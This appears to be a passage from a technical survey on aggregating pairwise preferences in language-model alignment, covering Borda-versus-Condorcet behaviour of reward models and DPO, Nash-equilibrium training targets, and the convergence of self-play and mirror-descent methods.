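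None of this requires a cycle. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people choosing a favourite colour:

| | first choice | second choice | third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | red | green | blue |
| Three people | blue | red | green |

Blue is the Condorcet winner, and three of the five people rank it first. But across all five people's pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so the Borda rule picks red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated 2,048 comparisons from this population and used them to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. The trained model answered red almost every time. When they removed green from the choices, the same procedure produced a model that answered blue.

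One can defend red as a compromise, since nobody puts it last. It is harder to defend a method that changes its choice between red and blue because of green, which everyone ranks below red.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same weakness. DPO skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, but with enough data it too favours responses by Borda score. The higher a response's score, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the reference policy. In one of the paper's examples, two equally common types of user disagree about which of two responses is better. Raising the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the first two. The example assumes unlimited data, so collecting more would not prevent the reversal.

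### Collapse to one response

After the fit, the policy maximises its average score. Without a KL penalty, it does best by always giving the top-scoring response, however small its lead.

With a penalty, the result depends on the penalty's weight, τ. If A, B and C start out equally likely, A's lead of 0.405 gives it a probability of 43% when τ is 1, 97% when τ is 0.1 and 99.9% when τ is 0.05. At τ = 0.05 the policy almost always answers A, even though the judge prefers C to A 60% of the time. A strong penalty prevents this collapse, but only by keeping the policy close to the reference policy, whose probabilities need not reflect the judge's preferences.

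In a perfectly balanced cycle, such as Condorcet's three voters, every response has the same Borda score and accidents of training decide the outcome. Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran this case with three colours. Their trained model answered green every time, although the preferences favoured no colour over the others. (The Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, would give each colour a third.)

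Munos and colleagues describe how sensitive this makes the result. In their example, three types of people, each about a third of the population, have preferences that together form a cycle. If the first type is slightly less common than the other two, one response gets the highest score, and a policy trained without a penalty gives only that response. If the first type is slightly more common, the policy gives only a different one. Shifting that type's share by one percentage point puts the top response only about 0.01 ahead of the next, but that is enough for the policy to give only the top response.

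### The case for a single score

A single score takes little compute because the reward model processes each response once and can score a new response without comparing it to others. Fitting a single score also averages out noise well. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if random errors in judging are independent and have the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the fit ranks responses by their average quality. The errors don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

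Averaging also helps with accidental cycles. In the earlier example, the judge's single error, preferring the worst of eight responses to the best, created six cyclic triples. If the judge makes that error 55% of the time and picks the better response in every other pair 90% of the time, the best response is not a Condorcet winner. But it still has the highest average win rate, 0.84 against 0.79 for the runner-up, so the score ranks it first.

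Averaging works less well when the disagreement is systematic. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so training on a single criterion wasn't a good alternative.

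Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, offer another reason why reward models work well in practice. Datasets usually contain at most one label for each pair. If every pair has exactly one label, a response's average win rate is the share of the other responses it beat. If the labels contain a Condorcet winner, a response that beat all the others, it has the highest possible share, so the reward model ranks it first.

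But the winner in the labels may differ from the population's winner. If a randomly chosen person labels each pair in the colour example, red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time and blue does 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases the labels form a cycle, although the population's preferences don't. A network that generalises across similar prompts pools many such labels, which probably brings it back towards the Borda ranking.

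When a dataset has several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing each pair's labels with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue beats both others, so it comes first. This works only when a Condorcet winner exists. In the cycle of A, B and C, each response beats one other, so the fit gives all three the same score and the choice among them depends on training noise.

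## The Nash equilibrium as the target of training

When a judge's preferences form a cycle, each response in the cycle loses to another, so scoring them cannot identify a best one. Munos and colleagues keep the judge's pairwise preferences but change the goal to finding a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy may need to be a mixture of responses.

### The preference game

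In the preference game, two players each submit a policy for the same prompt. The judge compares one response from each, and a player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its response. The first player gets P(π ≻ π′) and the second gets 1 − P(π ≻ π′). A player who prepares for the strongest possible opponent solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because the opponent can submit the same policy and tie. With finitely many responses, some policy does guarantee one half. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the highest win rate the first player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the second player can hold the first. That rate can't be below one half, because the first player can copy the second player's policy. If both players use a policy that guarantees one half, neither gains by switching, so they are at a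 Nash equilibrium. The argument relies on antisymmetry, meaning that the two players' win rates always sum to one.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues credit the idea to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984), who studied it as a voting rule whose outcome is a lottery over candidates, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Dudík and colleagues named it the von Neumann winner in 2015, in work on dueling bandits, where an algorithm learns by comparing two options at a time. Munos and colleagues made it a training target for language models in 2023. Linear programming solves a small game exactly, but a language model has too many possible responses to list, so training has to approach the equilibrium step by step and may circle around it instead.

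### Solving the three-response cycle

In the running example, the judge prefers A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 60%. The margins above one half are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Let a, b and c be the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C. If all three are positive, each response must win exactly half the time against the mixture, since an opponent could otherwise gain by always giving the response that wins more. That requires

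0.3b − 0.1c = 0 (for A),
0.2c − 0.3a = 0 (for B),
0.1a − 0.2b = 0 (for C).

The solution is a = 1/3, b = 1/6 and c = 1/2. In any three-response cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the highest probability because A beats B by the widest margin.

| Response | Win rate against the equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| A | 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.5 |
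| B | 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.5 |
| C | 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

The most likely response is C, although A has the highest Borda score. A beats B by three times the margin by which it loses to C, so the mixture must make C three times as likely as B to keep A from beating it on average.

The rule can therefore make a response less likely when people come to like it more. If the judge's preference for A over B rose from 80% to 90%, A's probability would fall from 33% to 29%, while C's would rise to 57%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this lack of monotonicity among the rule's weaknesses.

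### Which responses the equilibrium includes

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, and that this equilibrium is unique. Any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to the Condorcet winner. A single response that isn't a Condorcet winner can't be an equilibrium, because some other response beats it. Without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses, because a mixture of two would lose to the preferred one.

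A cycle therefore affects the equilibrium only if it is at the top. In one of Liu, Long and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them 51% to 53% of the time, and the equilibrium always gives the fourth. In the earlier example of five people choosing a colour, the equilibrium is blue whether or not green is an option. Paraphrases don't distort the result either. If there were three equally good versions of C, they would share C's probability of one half, and A and B would keep theirs.

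When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium mixes only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. The equilibrium uses every member of a three-member Smith set but may leave out some members of a larger one. Liu, Long and colleagues give a cycle of four responses in which the equilibrium plays three of them with probability one third each and never plays the fourth, which would win 44% of the time against that mixture.

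Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked how much of this depends on using the raw preference as the payoff. They replaced P with Ψ(P) for a general function Ψ. The solution always picks out an existing Condorcet winner if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.

For functions that are continuous at 1/2, staying within the Smith set also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), which makes the game symmetric between the players. The log-odds satisfy both conditions. So does the raw preference. A payoff that counts only which response the majority prefers isn't continuous, but Shi and colleagues show that it stays within the Smith set too. The choice does affect the probabilities inside a cycle:

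| Payoff in the running example | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference probability | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Log-odds | 32.1% | 15.4% | 52.5% |
| Majority verdict only | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A learned preference model can give quite inaccurate probabilities and still lead to the Condorcet winner, provided it gets the majority right in every pair and treats identical responses as tied. When the top responses form a cycle, errors in the probabilities change the equilibrium's mixture of responses. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use don't guarantee that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1, so a policy trained on them may put probability on responses outside the Smith set.

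### How much average utility it can lose

Win rates show which response people prefer, but only partly reflect how strongly they prefer it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss in average utility. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses between two responses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with β times that user's utilities as the scores. A higher β makes choices more consistent. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, for the population that makes this ratio largest.

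With unlimited data, the equilibrium's distortion is

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. The proof uses the fact that the equilibrium wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility. If U is the equilibrium's average utility and U* is the highest possible, then

equilibrium's win rate − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · U − ℓ · U*),

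where L = 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at its centre and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. The left side can't be negative, so U*/U is at most L/ℓ, which equals the expression above.

No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per user when there are many responses. To see why, suppose β = 5 and about 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from the others. The remaining 80% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority almost always picks the special response, and the majority rejects it only 62% of the time, so it ties with every other response. The others also tie with each other, so no method can tell from the comparisons which response is special, even though its average utility is 0.2 and the others' is 0.08.

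Without a limit on KL divergence, reward models have a distortion of at least about β when β is large, twice the equilibrium's. With a limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in β if the responses in the comparison data differ greatly from those the reference policy produces, while the equilibrium's bound stays the same.

The bound assumes that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it doesn't cover cycles as strong as the running example, whose links add up to more than 2.

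An equilibrium policy can raise average welfare while lowering it for some groups of users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and examined six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. A single equilibrium policy raised average welfare over a uniform choice of coffee but lowered it for several groups. Its distortion for the worst-off group (lower is better) averaged 1.28, compared with 1.12 for the uniform choice. A policy that could choose coffees with different probabilities for different groups reached 1.08, but it requires some information about the users.

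### Adding a KL penalty

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty by charging both players for moving away from the reference policy, so that the first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Against a fixed opponent, the first player faces the same problem as in training on a reward, so the earlier formula for the ideal policy applies, with the win rate P(y ≻ π′) as the reward for y. At equilibrium the opponent's policy is the same as the player's own, which gives

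π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

The policy appears on both sides, so the rewards change as it does. If A becomes more common, C's win rate rises and B's falls. With a reference policy that gives A, B and C equal probability, the solutions for the running example are:

| τ | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35.6% | 32.0% | 32.4% |
| 0.1 | 43.7% | 19.6% | 36.6% |
| 0.01 | 35.2% | 16.1% | 48.7% |
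| No penalty | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% |

When τ is large, the policy stays close to the reference policy, so each response's win rate against it is close to that response's Borda score against the reference policy. A has the highest Borda score and gains the most, though C would gain the most if the reference policy mostly gave A. When τ is small, slight differences in win rate have a large effect, so the policy can only settle where the win rates are nearly equal, which is close to the equilibrium of the game without a penalty. C overtakes A once τ falls below about 0.055, whereas a policy trained on a Bradley–Terry score collapses to A.

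### Objections to the equilibrium

Kim and colleagues object that a tiny majority determines the whole outcome. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, the equilibrium policy always gives the first, and a shift of two points makes it always give the second. Any method that always chooses the Condorcet winner does the same. One can defend this choice by arguing that a majority would prefer it to any mixture, but that won't satisfy someone who thinks the 49% should sometimes get the response they prefer.

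Munos and colleagues describe the equilibrium as less sensitive to small changes than a reward model. In their example of three types of people, shifting one type's share by a percentage point changes each response's probability by at most a point. That holds only while every preference in the cycle is reasonably strong. If the preference for C over A in the running example weakened to 50.1%, A would have a probability of 40%. At 49.9%, A would be the Condorcet winner and have a probability of 100%. A KL penalty smooths such jumps. If two responses start out equally likely and one is preferred 51% of the time, that response gets 73% of the probability when τ is 0.01 and 52% when τ is 0.1.

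Preference matching is a stricter requirement. It requires a response's probability to reflect its support, so that a 51% favourite appears 51% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff rule can make these target probabilities the unique equilibrium in every case if it meets three conditions. The payoff between two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, a response's payoff against itself is a constant, and neither depends on the number of possible responses. A solution exists if the payoff may depend on the number of responses, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

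The result also concerns games without a KL penalty. The formula for the penalised equilibrium gives exactly the matching policy if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the payoff is the log-odds, the reference policy is uniform and τ is 1. But a real reference policy is far from uniform, so this doesn't solve the practical problem.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) raises a different concern, that random answers may be undesirable where consistency and reliability matter. Two people who ask the same medical question could get different advice. Randomising is easier to defend when the cycle comes from disagreement between people and each response is somebody's favourite than when it comes from one judge's inconsistency, in which case the mixture represents nobody's views.

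The equilibrium can also be bad when the judge makes mistakes. In the earlier example of eight responses, the judge slightly prefers the worst to the best but usually gets every other pair right. The Borda score still ranks the best response first, but the equilibrium policy gives it only 47% of the time, the second-best 6%, and the worst 47%. The worst response gets so much probability because it narrowly beats the best one, so a policy that always gave the best response would lose to it. Under the judge's preferences, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, but this implies good responses only if those preferences track quality.

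### Rival targets

When a judge assesses several criteria separately, another possible target is a Blackwell winner. Two other proposals start from one overall preference, as the Nash equilibrium does.

Pásztor and colleagues have one player, the leader, commit to a response, which the other player, the follower, sees before choosing its own. Economists call the solution of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium. Without a KL penalty, the follower chooses whichever response does best against the leader's, and the leader chooses the response with the highest win rate against its strongest rival. In the running example, these worst-case win rates are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C, so the leader always chooses A and the follower chooses C.

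The leader has no reason to randomise, which removes the objection about inconsistent answers. It also picks the best response in the example of eight responses. But it can choose a response outside the Smith set. Suppose that three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 80% of the time, and a fourth loses to all three by 51% to 49%. The leader chooses the fourth because its worst defeat is the narrowest, whereas the Nash equilibrium gives it zero probability.

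The follower is also useful for revising an answer that a user rejects. Applied repeatedly in the running example, it moves from A to C to B, so three attempts cover every response in the cycle. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the follower's answers beat those of policies trained on a reward or towards the Nash equilibrium, while the leader did about as well as the Nash policy. The follower had the advantage of seeing another answer first, which requires generating two answers instead of one.

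Kim and colleagues aim for proportional representation. They assume that each person ranks all the responses consistently, and require the policy to give each response a probability of at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Choosing a random person and giving that person's favourite would match the shares exactly. But pairwise comparisons don't fully determine those shares, because populations with different favourites can produce the same win rates. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are compatible with the comparisons and build the policy from those.

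Proportional representation gives each response a share equal to the fraction of people who rank it first, so it assumes that the win rates come from people with consistent rankings. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to each alternative, so A's share can't exceed its lowest win rate. For Condorcet's three voters, every response's lowest win rate is 1/3, and the shares must add up to 1, so each share is exactly 1/3. In the running example, the lowest win rates are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to only 0.9. No group of people with consistent rankings could produce those win rates, so proportional representation is undefined there. The Nash equilibrium is still defined because it doesn't require consistent rankings.

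Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing the Condorcet winner, since a policy that gives all its probability to a 51% favourite leaves none for the other 49%. Kim and colleagues add a setting that moves the policy gradually from one aim towards the other, so developers must decide how much a narrow majority should count.

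## Whether self-play reaches the equilibrium or circles around it

The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is self-play, which trains the policy against itself. Each training step makes responses that beat the current policy more likely and responses that lose to it less likely. If the judge's top responses form a cycle, the policy doesn't converge under this update.

### The chase

In the running example, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. Self-play keeps moving the policy toward the best reply to its current version, so it goes from A to C, then to B and back to A.

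With a step size η, the update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

Game theorists call this multiplicative weights. It is a case of mirror descent, a family of methods that improve the policy while penalizing its distance from the previous version.

Suppose the policy starts with equal probabilities and η is 10, a step large enough to make the motion easy to see. Against this starting policy, A wins 56.7% of the time, and B and C each win 46.7%. The first step therefore multiplies A's probability relative to the others by exp(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7, which raises A to 58%. The table below shows later steps, and its last column gives KL(π* ‖ π), the divergence from the equilibrium π* (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) to the policy.

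| Step | A | B | C | Best reply and its win rate | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | A, 56.7% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 74.3% | 4.9% | 20.8% | C, 56.5% | 0.38 |
| 7 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 94.6% | B, 67.9% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 85.7% | 13.4% | A, 74.4% | 1.60 |
| 13 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.1% | C, 59.1% | 3.13 |

After 13 steps the policy has gone round once, and it is much further from the equilibrium than when it started.

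### Why the policy orbits

The motion is easiest to analyse when the steps are infinitely small. The update then becomes the replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which each response grows or shrinks according to how far its win rate is from one half:

d log π(y)/dt = P(y ≻ π) − 1/2.

Only the policy changes over time, so the divergence from the equilibrium changes at the rate

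d KL(π* ‖ π)/dt = −Σ π*(y) · d log π(y)/dt = 1/2 − P(π* ≻ π).

If the equilibrium uses every response, each response wins half the time against it. Every policy therefore ties with it, the right-hand side is zero, and the divergence never changes. In the running example, a² · b · c³ stays constant, where a, b and c are the probabilities of A, B and C. The policy moves in a closed loop around the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, one loop takes about 63 units of time.

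Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that, for a wide class of learning rules in zero-sum games, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

The same equation shows that if there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium beats every other policy, so the divergence falls until the policy reaches it. The policy keeps moving only when there is a cycle at the top, and even then the probability of responses that lose to every member of the cycle falls toward zero.

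Real training takes finite steps, and these make the orbit spiral outward. When the equilibrium uses every response, one step changes the divergence by

log Σ π_t(y) · exp(η · (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)).

The margins P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 average to zero under the current policy. Because the exponential is convex, the sum is at least 1, and it exceeds 1 unless every response already ties with the policy. The divergence therefore grows at every step. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) explains that discrete steps only approximate the continuous motion, so they do not conserve the quantity that the continuous motion conserves.

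Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. Near the equilibrium in the running example, a step size of 1 increases the divergence by about 1% per step, which nearly doubles it over a loop of 63 steps. With a step size of 0.1, a loop takes about 630 steps and increases the divergence by about 6%.

### Averaging the past policies

The policy never settles, but its average over time converges. Over a closed loop, each log π(y) returns to its starting value, so its average rate of change is zero and each response's average win rate is one half. That average is also the response's win rate against the average policy. The average policy therefore ties with every response, which makes it the equilibrium.

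The effect appears even with the large steps in the table. The average of the policies from step 0 to step 12 is 28.8% A, 25.7% B and 45.5% C, and no response beats this average more than 53.2% of the time.

Swamy and colleagues build their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), on this property. SPO trains a single policy, whereas the standard approach trains two against each other, which doubles the memory needed and is often unstable. If two players start with the same policy, each faces the same opponent, and antisymmetry gives both the same payoffs. They therefore make the same update and remain identical, so the second player is redundant.

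Their main theorem bounds the error of the average policy by 2 · Regret(T)/T after T steps. Regret(T) is the best single response's total score against the sequence of policies minus the policies' own total. Each policy ties with itself and scores 1/2 per step, so the policies' total is T/2. The best response's total is then at most T/2 + Regret(T), so its win rate against the average policy is at most 1/2 + Regret(T)/T. The factor of 2 comes from adding the two players' possible gains.

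For standard learning rules, Regret(T)/T shrinks like 1/√T, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. When one policy clearly beats all the others, Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate of about 1/T.

In the simplest control problem used to test SPO, three groups of raters each had consistent preferences, but their combined preferences over three options were cyclic. SPO found the equilibrium mixture almost exactly for a range of group sizes. Training against a reward model typically led the policy to choose a single option, even though the model was continually updated with new comparisons.

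In another test, a simulated four-legged robot moved on a plane, and the judge preferred whichever run ended slightly further round a circle. The equilibrium spreads the end points evenly around the circle. During training, the robot's end point swept round in full circles, so SPO matched the equilibrium only on average. This is the predicted orbit, here in a neural network policy. When the researchers flipped some verdicts at random, SPO did noticeably worse than training with a reward model on some tasks, probably because fitting a reward model averages out noise.

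An average policy is awkward to deploy with a large language model. Averaging the networks' parameters doesn't average their response probabilities, so developers would have to keep the past models and choose one at random for each response. At two bytes per parameter, 1,000 copies of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 terabytes. Developers could train a new model to imitate the mixture, but this adds a training stage with its own errors. Most later methods are therefore designed for last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

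### How a KL penalty turns the orbit inward

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy gives the policy a steady pull toward one point. In continuous time, with weight τ on the penalty, the divergence from the penalised game's equilibrium π*_τ changes at the rate

d KL(π*_τ ‖ π)/dt = −τ · [KL(π*_τ ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ π*_τ)].

The judge's preferences drop out again, leaving only the penalty's contribution, which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. The orbit therefore becomes an inward spiral. In the running example, one loop near the equilibrium cuts the divergence to about 28% of its previous value when τ is 0.01. When τ is 0.1, the divergence almost disappears within one loop.

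With finite steps, the policy spirals inward only if the penalty is strong enough to overcome the outward drift. For τ = 0.01 and a uniform reference policy, the policy near the equilibrium spirals inward if η is below about 2 and outward if η is larger.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this balance when developers train in rounds. In each round, a share λ of the responses to be compared comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The penalty's reference is a geometric mixture with weight α on the current policy and 1 − α on a fixed one. For a balanced three-response cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + m, the policy fails to settle if

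α² + m²λ² / (3τ²) > 1.

If the reference is always the current policy (α = 1), self-play fails to converge however strong the penalty is, because nothing anchors the policy to a fixed point. Even a fixed reference (α = 0) may not be enough. If each response beats the next 80% of the time and all comparisons use the current policy's responses, the policy circles when τ is below 0.17, and a second theorem guarantees convergence when τ is above 0.26. Neither result covers the values in between. Taking half of the responses from a fixed source lowers the threshold for circling from 0.17 to 0.087.

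Chen, He and colleagues also simulated training on 118 cyclic preference tables, each covering four responses. They built the tables from human ratings by comparing each pair on one randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness. Oscillations grew as the reference followed the current policy more closely or the penalty weakened. Each simulated policy was a list of four probabilities, so the result confirms the mathematics on realistic ratings but doesn't show that a trained language model would oscillate.

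### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD, short for Nash mirror descent, to converge without an average. Each step has two parts. The first mixes the current policy with the reference policy:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).

The second applies the self-play update to the mixture, which also serves as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_mix)).

For example, let the current policy be 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, the reference policy uniform, τ = 0.1 and η = 1. The mixture is 76.5% A and 11.8% each of B and C. C does best against it and B does worst, so the new policy is 78.1% A, 9.6% B and 12.4% C. Only the current and reference policies need to be in memory.

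Munos and colleagues prove that each step satisfies

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The first term shrinks the error, and the second is the cost of taking finite steps. With a fixed step size, the bound stops improving at 2η/τ. If the step size instead shrinks as 2/(τ(t + 2)), then after T steps

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

With τ = 0.1, the bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. With τ = 0.01, the same guarantee takes 800,000. These are worst-case figures that hold for any number of responses, and they can be very loose. In the running example with τ = 0.1, a uniform policy starts at a divergence of 0.05, so it already meets the target that the bound guarantees after 8,000 steps.

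### Faster methods

Several methods converge linearly, meaning that the error falls by at least a fixed fraction at each step. One is ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game, which differs from Nash-MD only in using the current policy as the opponent instead of the mixture. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) shows that each step multiplies the bound on the divergence by 1 − ητ/2 if η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5). With τ = 0.1 and the largest allowed η, about 470 steps reduce the bound a hundredfold. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proves a slower 1/T rate for the same update with a shrinking step size, assuming that the policy's probabilities stay within a fixed factor of the reference policy's.

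*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) treats the reference policy as a magnet that attracts the current one. Its update shrinks the error by a factor of 1/(1 + ητ) per step. The paper also quotes a theorem that this update is equivalent to mirror descent on the penalised game with a slightly different step size.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) propose *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, which makes a trial update, then returns to the current policy and updates it using win rates against the trial policy. This corrects for the opponent's next move and multiplies the error by 1 − ητ at each step, but each step requires two updates. The proof also limits the step size η to 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With τ = 0.1 and the largest η allowed, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 325 steps for three responses and 92,000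 for a thousand. A language model can produce far more responses than that, so the guaranteed rate is too slow to be useful, although the method may work with larger steps than the proof allows.

Zhou and colleagues list mirror descent as converging only on average, even in the penalised game. This conflicts with the proofs by Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues and by Zhang, Yu and colleagues. The simulations that Zhou and colleagues ran fit those proofs better. Mirror descent performed about as well as EGPO under stronger penalties, and EGPO's advantage was largest when the penalty was weak (τ = 0.01).

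The penalty also shifts the equilibrium. In the running example with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the penalised equilibrium loses to A 52.2% of the time. There are two ways to remove this shift.

COMAL solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. In the running example, the first round cuts the divergence from the original equilibrium from 0.087 to 0.038. Magnetic Preference Optimization also refreshes its reference policy periodically. A reference policy that follows the current one at every step has been found to cause instability, because it moves before the policy can settle. COMAL avoids this by keeping the reference fixed until the policy has settled.

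Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues compared methods on a cycle of three responses, where the preferences were 90%, 90% and 80%. Ordinary mirror descent kept circling, and repeated rounds of DPO jumped from one nearly pure response to another. Mirror descent with a penalty converged to a mixture that was not the equilibrium, while COMAL reached the equilibrium. The proof that COMAL converges assumes that it solves each penalised game exactly and that some equilibrium uses every response the starting model can give.

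The other approach is optimism, which needs no penalty. The policy predicts its opponent's next move from the last two, using twice the latest win rates minus the previous ones. In the running example with η = 1, the divergence near the equilibrium shrinks by about 1% per step, while with the plain update it grows by about 1%. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that optimistic multiplicative weights converges linearly to the original equilibrium after an initial period of oscillation.

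That theorem requires an equilibrium in which every response has nonzero probability. Most strings that a language model could produce are nonsense and lose to any sensible answer, so no such equilibrium exists. The convergence rate also depends on the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. Chen, Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Cai and colleagues that the current policy can converge arbitrarily slowly under this method, even in games with two actions per player.

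| Method | Bound for the current policy | Equilibrium reached | Cost or condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain self-play, as in SPO | none; the average's error falls like 1/√T | original | needs the past policies |
| Nash-MD | 8/(τ²(T + 1)) | penalised | shrinking steps |
| Mirror descent with a penalty | factor of 1 − ητ/2 per step | penalised | small steps |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | factor of 1/(1 + ητ) per step | penalised; original if the reference is refreshed | small steps |
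| EGPO | factor of 1 − ητ per step | penalised; close to the original if τ is tiny | two updates per step; step limit depends on n |
| COMAL | converges, with no stated rate | original | must solve a game in each round |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | linear after an initial period | original | equilibrium must use every response |

### What the theorems leave out

Most of these results assume that training uses every response's exact win rate against the current policy. In practice, it uses a few verdicts on a few sampled responses. Plain self-play still drifts outward with sampling. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that each randomised step moves the players away from equilibrium on average.

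EGPO's analysis allows for noisy win rates. The noise adds 4σ² · log(3n)/τ to the bound, where σ² measures the noise's variance, n is the number of responses and τ is the strength of the penalty. Further training doesn't remove this term. With three responses and τ = 0.1, keeping the term below 0.1 takes about 220 comparisons per response at every update. A stronger penalty reduces the effect of noise but moves the equilibrium further from the original one.

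Guarantees are weaker still when training gets feedback only on the responses it samples. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) gives a rate for this setting at which halving the error takes about 16 times as many steps. When win rates are known exactly, *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gets a rate of about log(n)/T by constructing an algorithm whose current policy is the average of another algorithm's policies. Applying this to a language model would still require representing that average in one network.

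The theorems also assume that each response has its own adjustable probability. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that moves it toward the equilibrium on one prompt can move it away on another. Many methods define each new policy as the solution to an optimisation problem, but training approximates that solution with a few gradient steps. Zhou and colleagues warn that the approximation errors can accumulate, and they designed EGPO so that each update is a single gradient step.

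Clipping is another difference between the proofs and practice. Many reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, stop rewarding changes in a token's probability beyond a set limit within one update. This restrains the policy's movement, but it isn't the KL penalty that the proofs use. When Wang, Ma and colleagues replaced their KL penalty with clipping in one experiment, performance fell.

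### Looking for cycles in language-model training

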